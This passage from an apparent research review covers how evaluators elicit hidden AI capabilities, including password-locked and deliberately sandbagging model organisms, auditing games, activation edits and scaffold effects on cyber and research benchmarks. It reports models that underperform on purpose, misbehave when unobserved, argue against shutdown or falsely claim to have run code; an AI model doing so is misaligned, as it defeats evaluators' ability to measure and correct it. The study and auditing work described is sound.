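A tester could in principle train 10, 100 and 1,000 parameters, fit the curve, and estimate how many it would take to recover 95% of the gap. This requires already knowing the score after full fine-tuning, so it can't predict that score, only how easily someone could reach it. The paper calls the relationship only a "potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching.

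The number of parameters needed also depends heavily on the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) used RL to train just 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which was within 5% of full fine-tuning. With supervised fine-tuning, the same model did best with at least a million trainable parameters. This may be because supervised training also pushes the model to copy the wording of the example solutions, while RL rewards only the correct result. Someone who had tried only supervised training might have concluded that the model had much more to learn than it did.

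Prompts, training examples and changed parameters are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program that has access to the model. The complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

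C(T at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

They define the information that the model contains about the task as the amount by which access to the model shortens the program:

I(T at δ; θ) = C(T at δ) − C(T at δ | θ)

In experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Models that had only been pre-trained could also do well, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. Post-training shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude. This evidence suggests that models could already reach high scores after pre-training, and that post-training made those scores much easier to reach.

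Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the shortest ones they found. Finding a short program proves that an ability is close to the surface, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't. They also measure only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. This matters for predicting misuse because a small number of bits shows that little information is missing from the model, but an attacker could still need a lot of work to find it. The password to a locked model may be only a few characters long, yet an attacker without it might never guess it. The 13 trained parameters fit into 26 bytes, but finding their values took an RL run.

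### Sampling before training

These measurements all involve some search or training. It takes less compute to sample many answers from the model before fine-tuning and check whether any are correct. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether this check predicts how quickly fine-tuning works. They used 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue that gives each medical abnormality a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination). They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each code 50 times, then trained it on all 800 for 20 passes through the data.

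On average, the model took 2.9 passes to learn the codes it had got right at least once in the 50 samples, and 11.4 to learn the rest. Within the first group, it took 1.0 pass to learn the codes with at least 10% of samples correct and 3.4 to learn the others. By the end of training, the model had learned 98.4% of the codes with at least one correct sample and 69.7% of those with none. The difference in speed remained after the researchers accounted for how often the terms and codes appeared in the medical literature.

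Sampling was much less useful for predicting which codes the model would eventually learn. The overall figure was 71.9%, so only about one code in twelve had produced a correct sample. Roughly nine in ten of the codes the model learned therefore had no correct samples. Some of these may have been latent too, because a code the model gets right 1% of the time has a 60% chance of producing no correct answer in 50 samples.

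Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on 400 terms from a second catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on another 400 held-back terms. The model picked up 5.8% of the held-back codes it had initially got wrong, and was more likely to pick up a code if it had produced the right answer in sampling. Since the training data did not contain these answers, training probably brought out something the model already had. But the researchers counted a code as learned if the model got it right at any of 20 checks, so some of these successes may have been flukes. Skills such as finding software flaws may also behave differently from codes a model has to memorise.

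### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned the restriction on parameters into a test for auditors. The auditor collects examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, usually for 100 steps, while allowing only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters to change. Another language model grades how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The auditor repeats this with all the trainable parameters and compares the two:

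R = score after training a fraction p / score after training all of them

A high R at a small p suggests that the model already had the behaviour. Some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so the auditor also needs a control. This can be a similar model believed to lack the behaviour, or a different behaviour that the model is believed to lack.

Kane and colleagues trained five model organisms, each of which misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. One stopped pointing out dangers to the user, and another argued against being shut down. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the five models from controls without the hidden behaviours. They then trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples of each behaviour, without the instructions that triggered it. After this training, every model organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its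 control did.

An auditor has to try several values of p. If too few parameters can change, neither model learns anything, and if all of them can change, the control learns the behaviour as well. The difference between the two models was usually largest when 3–10% of the parameters could change, but for a model that left tasks unfinished it was largest at 10–50%.

Other researchers had built seven models with hidden behaviours, and the method also distinguished these from the ordinary model they were based on, using examples related to the hidden behaviours but not identical. This is closer to what an auditor could do, although Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly, which may have made the task easier.

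They then tried it on models in which nobody had planted anything. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. For this larger model, Kane and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, and let 5% of them change. R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both of the other behaviours.

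This result concerns Qwen's propensities more than its capabilities, since the model can presumably write an angry message. Safety training may have made the two control behaviours harder for it to learn, which would exaggerate the difference. A test on Google's Gemma 3 is less open to this objection. Gemma needed fewer parameters to learn to express distress, which it was known to do in long conversations, than to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence. However, the fraction needed was 5% in that comparison and 15–25% when Kane and colleagues compared Gemma with other models, so a single cut-off would not be reliable.

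### Requirements for a real audit

EDL, parameter counts and limited-parameter fine-tuning all require examples of the target task or behaviour, so none can cover a kind of attack nobody has thought of. Limited-parameter fine-tuning also doesn't show which prompt would trigger the behaviour in use, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a user is to come across it.

The tester needs access to the weights, or a fine-tuning service that exposes enough of the training process. For EDL, the service would have to report the model's loss on each answer, measured before the model trains on that answer. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could modify existing services to support their method, which would let outside auditors use it without receiving the weights.

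A suitable control may be the hardest requirement to meet. Kane and colleagues could train a matching model without the hidden behaviour, but an auditor of a new frontier model cannot remove one ability and leave everything else the same. An older model may differ in many other ways. A different task can serve as the control, but it might be easier or harder to learn.

None of these studies shows that its measure works in a realistic audit. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other auditing tools under realistic conditions, and did not establish how often it raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor checks 200 possible behaviours, four of which are really hidden in the model. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor would get about ten false alarms and at most four correct detections, and would need another way to tell them apart.

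## Experiments on models with abilities hidden on purpose

A failed search for an ability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it if similar searches usually find abilities that are present. Researchers can measure how often searches succeed by using model organisms, which here are models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. They then try to elicit the ability without using their knowledge of how it was hidden, and record how much of it each method recovers.

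Most of these experiments use password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains the password. Researchers take the score without the password as the baseline and the score with it as the ceiling, then calculate what share of the gap an elicitation method recovers.

### Unlocking with demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024 and hid four main kinds of ability in them. The tasks were 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 could solve; 12,500 competition mathematics problems; 3,726 faulty programs whose error the model had to explain; and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters and were versions of Deepseek for the first three tasks and Mistral for the multiple-choice questions.

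To lock a model, Greenblatt and colleagues trained it to give good answers to problems that contained the password and to imitate a weaker Pythia model's answers to problems that didn't. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing, so a method could not succeed by memorising the test.

They then fine-tuned the locked models, without the password, on good answers from another source, such as GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were little better than four. On code and mathematics, the models recovered nearly all of it. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each one carries so little information. The answer to a four-option question is one letter, which gives 2 bits of information to a model that is guessing, whereas a worked solution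 is hundreds of tokens long.

Critiques stayed well below the ceiling no matter how many examples the models trained on. The models had learned their best critiques through RL, and the reference critiques used as demonstrations were hard for them to imitate. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own critiques instead, the locked model came very close to the ceiling. So the demonstrations caused the shortfall rather than the lock, but a real auditor would not have the strong model's own critiques to train on.

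Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below what they were capable of, and more examples did not help. This directly tested one premise of the fine-tuning argument, that training penalises underperformance, and the premise failed when the demonstrator was weaker than the model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The Llama 7B result makes a low score in such a test weaker evidence that a model lacks those abilities.

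As a check, they also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should not have raised scores. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so almost any further training may weaken such a lock a little.

An auditor may have good demonstrations for only some kinds of problem. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on 512 examples from one part of the locked material, such as one branch of mathematics, one level of difficulty, or only the code in a model locked on both code and mathematics. This usually recovered as much of the hidden ability as training on the full range, although the results varied by subject on the multiple-choice test. The method also worked when each part had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with. One explanation they offer is that correctness in general remains more prominent in the model than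 correctness in a particular subject, such as biology. Training on a kind of problem that had not been locked was not very effective.

### Unlocking with rewards alone

For cases without good demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues tried several methods that reward correct answers. In each of 50 rounds of expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems and trains on the 64 best answers. In iterated direct preference optimisation, the model writes two answers to each problem, and training makes the better one more likely.

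Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model seldom produced a correct solution for training to reinforce. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model to produce random tokens, RL recovered nothing. The formal results on RL predict that it depends on occasional success in this way, and here the models' performance with the password shows that they had the ability all along.

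Combining RL with medium-quality demonstrations often reached a high score in fewer steps than RL alone. A little supervised training probably raises the success rate enough to give RL some successful attempts to reinforce.

RL can also fail because a model holds back during training. Some of the models that Jang and colleagues specially trained did this, but fine-tuning on examples still unlocked their abilities.

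### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Greenblatt and colleagues' models were a poor test of prompting because nobody had tried to make them resistant to it. *The Elicitation Game*, which Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared a wider range of methods. It tested them on password-locked models and on models that had gone through circuit breaking, a further stage of training intended to make the hidden ability harder to elicit.

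According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions with prompting and with fine-tuning, but not with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. They therefore recommended fine-tuning.

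In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues later ran several methods on the same models, which come in a base Mistral version and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly without the password. Percentages for the methods that change the weights are averages over five runs.

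| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it (prefill) | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
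| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting scored between 50% and 58%, well above ordinary fine-tuning and the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is weak evidence against the recommendation to fine-tune, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only a few demonstrations and drew them from MMLU. Le and colleagues tested the same released models on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. If the models were locked on those questions, the MMLU demonstrations did not match the locked task. The fine-tuning results also varied greatly between runs. For the locked base model, fine-tuning all weights gave 28% on average with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a single run might have given an auditor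 almost any result from failure to near success.

Prompting was just as unreliable in another way, because the result depended on which prompt the tester chose. Starting the model's answer for it brought the circuit-broken base model to 61%, while five solved examples left it at 27%. A tester who tried only the solved examples could have concluded that prompting fails on this model. On the instruction-trained version, no method got past 39%.

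The evidence on fine-tuning circuit-broken models is also mixed. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model and recovered at most 19% of the gap by fine-tuning it. A forecaster therefore can't predict whether fine-tuning will work just from knowing that a model is circuit-broken, because the outcome also depends on the underlying model and on how its makers did the circuit-breaking training.

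### One demonstration in an auditing game

In the experiments so far, the people trying to unlock a model generally knew that it was locked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld this information in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partner organisations prepared five models, and another team had to work out which were sandbagging. The two that were, Cedar and Oak, came from a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of Greenblatt and colleagues' models. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges that required tools.

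The auditors' most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one correct demonstration of the task under test. They trained it for many passes on a transcript in which Claude Opus 4 solved a problem the model had struggled with. This fully restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models, and Cedar scored higher after training than it did with its password. The auditors ran out of time before they could train on the hacking challenges, so the result for Oak comes from a later test, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

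That later test raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. At least 22 of the 35 points therefore came from something other than removing the lock. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about the challenges, or brought out an ability that the original Llama model also does not show by default. An auditor who attributed the whole gain to concealment would have overestimated the hidden ability almost threefold.

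The same training also improved models that were hiding nothing. One benign model, Baobab, scored 10 points higher on a set of difficult science questions, and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 10 points higher on part of a reasoning test. Most models' scores on noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100%, but the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. So a large gain after training does not prove that a model was hiding an ability, or even that it had one.

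Part of the smaller gains may be luck, because the auditors picked the training pass that improved most on the evaluation itself, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Before they had permission to train the models, the auditors relied mostly on prompts. They tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Cedar improved less than some benign models did. Different benign models also responded to different prompts, so the auditors could not use one trusted model to judge how much improvement was normal. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 8 points, and the auditors rightly became suspicious of it. However, they were also suspicious of all three benign models.

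Training on a different task unlocked Cedar's hidden abilities but not Oak's. One demonstration from the science questions raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 points on noughts and crosses. A demonstration from the reasoning test raised Oak's score on that test by 7 points but did not improve its score on the hacking challenges. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen unlocking carry over between domains, but their models were locked in all of those domains, whereas Oak was locked on one narrow task. If a developer cannot build demonstrations of the dangerous task and trains on a safer substitute, the result is informative only if the model holds back on both tasks.

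Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had revealed hidden abilities in some earlier model organisms. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most tasks got worse. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the method worked earlier because the training data was much closer to the evaluation. The result counts against the argument that a helpful-only model needs no further elicitation, because Cedar and Oak hid their abilities by giving wrong answers that looked like ordinary attempts rather than by refusing.

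After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt the sandbagging before damaging the ability itself. The best score at any noise level was on average 9% higher than the original score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 4% higher on tasks where it performed well. The difference was too small and inconsistent to use on a single model. Models that had only been told to sandbag had often doubled their scores under noise, so a method that works on one kind of hidden ability can be nearly useless on another.

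Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluated task to remove any sandbagging, and give less weight to proving that it was there. These priorities are sensible for predicting what users could get out of a model, since a dangerous ability is equally dangerous whether the model hid it or testers failed to ask for it properly. Taylor and colleagues add that the method may not suit models with a distinctive style of reasoning, which another model's demonstrations could disrupt, or open-ended tasks such as research, for which nobody may be able to write a good example answer.

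### Editing a model's internal activity

Several methods published in late 2026 leave the weights alone and change a model's internal activity while it runs. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which hands a long list of numbers, h, to the next. Le and colleagues recorded these lists while a model answered honestly and while it was locked. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, and the position of h along that direction is a single number, h·v. Their method, reference-grafting, sets this number to t*, the average it takes in honest answers:

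h_new = h + (t* − h·v) v

In one Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the number was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the number about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount, which may be too small to reach this threshold. Le and colleagues use this to explain why steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*.

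On multiple-choice questions, grafting at five layers recovered 94–101% of the gap in scores between the locked and unlocked versions of eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did. (A figure above 100% means the edited model slightly outscored the unlocked one.) Grafting recovered 92–105% of the gap in three models specialised in code, but only 39% in a general-purpose model whose coding ability was locked.

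These figures depend on the password, because Le and colleagues used it to record the honest answers. Without the password, the method recovered only about 28% of the gap on dangerous-knowledge questions. With a few unlocked answers to harmless school science questions, it recovered about 90%, so the direction seems to encode the act of holding back rather than the specific knowledge withheld. But the direction did not carry over between kinds of lock. One taken from a model told to sandbag recovered almost nothing in a model trained to sandbag. An auditor would therefore need a sample of honest behaviour from a model that hides its ability in the same way, which may not be available.

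A multiple-choice score can make elicitation look complete when the model still can't do anything useful. Le and colleagues tested grafting on Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken model, and it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the genuine recovery was 35%.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied which layers of a model to edit to undo sandbagging. In their account, early layers record that the model should underperform, and a later layer uses this record to choose an answer. An edit works only between these two stages, because later layers restore the record if the edit comes too early, and the answer is already fixed if it comes too late. A single edit recovered at least 70%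 of the performance gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96% on held-out questions. It failed in all 15 runs with circuit-broken models, where no such interval exists.

For those models, Tan and colleagues stored the internal traces left by the password and inserted them into runs without it. This necessarily restored the full ability, because it is mathematically the same as putting the password in the prompt. Surprisingly, traces of a wrong password in the same format worked just as well, and a truncated password recovered part of the ability. By the same equivalence, typing the wrong password would also have unlocked the models. Their makers had not intended this, and a tester might have unlocked one by accident.

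Niyigaba and colleagues measured which attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier parts of the text, tend to vary together. They found that these groups of heads are more loosely connected when a model sandbags. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections raised the MMLU score of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which they had told to answer wrongly, from 24% to 53%. Training small adjustments to those heads on four correct examples raised it to 71%. Across all the models they tested, switching heads off lowered honest performance by at most 1.25 points.

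They applied the same training to the models from *The Elicitation Game*, and the last row of the table shows the results. Without the password, they used the prefilled answers in place of honest ones, as a real auditor could. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four models. On both base models, however, prefilling alone scored higher than the method, and an auditor can prefill answers without access to the weights if the developer's interface allows it.

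### How planted abilities differ from natural ones

Researchers who plant an ability in a model know exactly how it scores with the password, but that score is not always the most the model can do. Oak and Cedar both exceeded that score after training on one demonstration. A method that recovers 100% of the gap has removed the lock, but a better method might still raise the score further.

The main worry is that planted locks are easier to undo than natural ones. In most of these models, a short round of fine-tuning locked an ability that already worked, so a little more fine-tuning may reverse it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models (18 million parameters) that learned to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. They locked some models from the start of training and others only at the end. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock,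 although the total was still small. Nobody knows whether the factor would stay that small in a large language model trained on trillions of tokens.

Greenblatt and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. They had trained the strong version of each model to do its task well before hiding the ability, which may have made good answers easier to elicit than they would be in an ordinary model. They had also trained the weak models to imitate strong answers, which gave RL some successes to reinforce, and an ordinary model might not produce any.

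*An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports trouble training model organisms that kept their abilities hidden after even weak retraining. The researchers instead used models instructed to sandbag. Retraining stopped the sandbagging by making these models worse at following instructions in general, which would do little against a model that underperforms for some other reason.

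Abilities hidden on purpose could also be harder to elicit than those that ordinary models fail to show. Many ordinary models underperform only because of a clumsy prompt and, unlike the circuit-broken models, have not been trained to resist a better one. Taylor and colleagues are similarly unsure how real sandbagging would compare with their experiments. Their models underperformed out of fixed habit, without needing to reason about when to do so. A model that did need to reason about this might reveal its sandbagging in its written reasoning, or might adapt to the attempt to elicit its ability.

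The samples are also small. Taylor and colleagues' final game had two sandbagging models, and a method that works half the time would succeed on both 25% of the time. Most of the other locked models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks had a clear right answer. None of the experiments hid the ability to carry out a project lasting days, which is closer to what worries evaluators of current agents.

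Tan and colleagues' results show how much a prediction depends on the type of lock. An auditor might start with a 30% estimate that a model is hiding some ability, then find nothing with an edit of this kind. The estimate should fall to about 6% if the method works as often as it did without circuit breaking (85% of runs). It should stay at 30% if the model resembles the circuit-broken ones, on which the method never worked. To choose between these figures, the auditor would have to know how abilities are hidden in models that nobody has locked. Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few such natural cases when they began this line of work.

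## Changing the prompt and the scaffold

Researchers can keep a model's weights fixed, change the instructions, examples, tools or surrounding software, and measure how much the score changes. An ordinary model has no password that would reveal its full ability, so the best score they find is only a lower bound on that ability. But if the gains follow a pattern, a forecaster could use it to estimate what the next prompt or scaffold will elicit.

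### Chain-of-thought prompting

In the early 2020s, people often tested a language model by showing it a few questions with their answers and then asking a new one. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each answer. One example showed that Roger started with 5 tennis balls, that two cans of 3 make 6 more, and that 5 + 6 = 11, rather than giving only the answer, 11. With no further training of either model, eight such examples raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%.

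*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" makes models write out their reasoning even without examples. This suggests that the models did not learn the method from the examples. The instruction contains no arithmetic, so it is a reasonable prompt by almost any standard.

Wei and colleagues also used another Google model, LaMDA, to study why writing out the working helped. Having the model write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, made almost no difference. Having it give the reasoning after the answer made almost no difference either.

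The results depended on who wrote the examples. In one task, the model had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after some people had flipped it and others had not. It scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50% when the examples left out the working. For reversing a list of five items, two researchers could not write a prompt that worked, but with a third researcher's prompt the model solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they could reasonably have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

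Wei and colleagues suggested that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when a task needs several steps, the model is large, and scores with ordinary prompts improve little as models get larger. On one-step arithmetic problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either kind of prompt. On GSM8K, the smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 4.9% with ordinary prompts and 4.1% with chain-of-thought prompts. Wei and colleagues based their rule on these same experiments, so it still needed testing on new tasks and models.

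### Compute-equivalent gain

A 39-point gain in arithmetic is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by asking how much more training computation would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a similar model that reaches the improved score without the new prompt or tool. For example, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 29.9% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored 17.9% without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about nine times as much computation. On this test, C′ was therefore at least about nine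 times C.

The gain from a single technique varied widely between tasks. Solved examples in the prompt were worth about a twofold increase in training compute on questions about everyday physics, but more than a 26-fold increase on SuperGLUE, a mixed set of language tasks. A little fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine was worth more than a 20-fold increase on factual and mathematical questions, but gave no significant gain on translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. GPT-3.5 with a scaffold that let it search through many possible programs beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt. The scaffold was worth more than a tenfold increase, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold.

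Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single one. Many are lower bounds. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that the model cannot do at all without a scaffold, such as running laboratory equipment, and a scaffold may matter most for these tasks.

Forecasts based on these figures will also tend to be too high, because the figures mostly come from papers that introduced a technique, and researchers rarely publish a prompt that did nothing. A tester should expect a smaller gain than these figures from the next idea they try.

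### Models that reason without being asked

The compute-equivalent gain from chain-of-thought prompting has shrunk between model generations, which makes it less useful for forecasting. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models. Since then, developers have trained many models to write out their reasoning by default. These models already think step by step without being asked, so most of the old gain is now part of their baseline performance.

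A tester can instead vary how much reasoning the model does. Anthropic did this with its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four sets of biology questions. More reasoning improved the score on only one set, which asked the model to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Graders of its answers to questions about biological weapons also remarked that its thinking mode often did not seem to help.

Wei and colleagues' rule explains part of this, since a question that tests recall gives a model little to work out. But two of the sets that did not improve involved manipulating DNA sequences and planning how to clone genes. Both seem to need several steps, so a forecaster using the rule would probably have expected gains there too.

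### Google's re-test of Meta's cyber evaluation

A test can leave out more than reasoning. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which included tests of whether models could exploit memory flaws in short programs. A model received the whole source code and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw, without writing any reasoning or running the program. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack and defence.

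Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this set-up was unrealistically hard. Their scaffold, Naptime, let a model browse the code, run Python scripts, inspect the program with a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

Barnett and Thiergart cite a rise from 5% to 100% in the average score on the buffer-overflow tests, which gave half marks for a partial solution. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's method, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.02, and every success by any model was partial. With ten attempts, the score was only 0.12 using Meta's prompt, compared with 1.00 using Naptime, so extra attempts alone explain little of the gain.

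The table shows average scores on a single attempt, including scores on a second group of tests that required the model to crash a program. The scores for this second group come from a version of the tests from which Glazunov and Brand had removed an easy, unintended solution.

| Model | Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
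|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

On memory corruption, the scaffold slightly lowered the scores of two of the four models, although all four did better with it when they had 20 attempts. Some of the improvement over Meta's published results on these tests came from better measurement. Before removing the easy solution, Glazunov and Brand added software that detected crashes more reliably, and this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32.

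Gemini 1.5 Flash did poorly on the buffer-overflow tests mostly because neither Meta's prompt nor the first Naptime prompt told it that it had to exploit a flaw. Adding a sentence that said so raised its score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models also struggle to carry out a long series of tool calls without a mistake. Without trying the added sentence, a tester could easily have concluded that the model was too weak to use the scaffold.

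None of this showed that the models were dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers. The Google team that continued the project later found a flaw in a widely used open-source program. But Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the team as saying that a conventional tool, which runs a program on many unusual inputs, would probably have been at least as effective.

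### Two scores for Claude on RE-Bench

Another frequently cited case is less clear. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares two scores for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on four of the machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench. METR, which built RE-Bench, had obtained 0.51. Anthropic later obtained 0.21 for the same model and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was thus about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there may have been a good reason for it.

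On this scale, the solution that the tester gives the model scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Anthropic's own report gives 0.2386 for Sonnet 3.7 and shows Sonnet 3.6 only in a chart. It states that Anthropic had modified the tasks and that infrastructure differences made the scores "not directly comparable" with METR's.

The number of attempts may matter more than either of these differences. METR reported the best score from several runs, using two scaffolds. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to 0, so the best run can be far above the average. Stein-Perlman mentions that Google DeepMind's score on a different AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. A similar effect could account for the whole difference on RE-Bench. The Naptime study is much better evidence of what a scaffold can add, because the same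 people ran both methods and reported equal numbers of attempts.

### Scaffolds for newer models

A comparison on CORE-Bench in late 2025 shows how much the best scaffold can depend on the model. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and did worse with Claude Code.

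The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the scaffold. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer model was worse at this work. Even if they had first tested both scaffolds on Opus 4.1, they would have chosen CORE-Agent and underestimated its successor's score by 36 percentage points. Nine of the tasks had grading errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain. One possible explanation is that developers increasingly train models to use the developers' own tools, but this comparison did not test that.

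A scaffold can also do part of the task itself. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet four challenges that involved breaking into several connected machines, and the model solved none of them in 30 attempts each. In another test, the model used Incalmo, a scaffold that handles the low-level steps of an attack, and extracted all the target data from two of three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, with five attempts at each.

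The two tests used different challenges, so they do not show how much Incalmo added. Some of the skill was in the software, which raises the same question as the French–English dictionary pasted into a translation prompt. Whatever the answer, a customer who has the software can use it with the model, but Anthropic noted that Incalmo did not yet work outside those scenarios.

Much smaller design choices can also affect results. When Anthropic built a scaffold for testing Claude on software repairs, it tried several ways for the model to edit a file. The most reliable required the model to give the exact text to replace and the new text. If the old text did not appear exactly once in the file, the tool returned an error and the model could try again. With a less reliable tool, a model might fail the test even after working out the correct repair.

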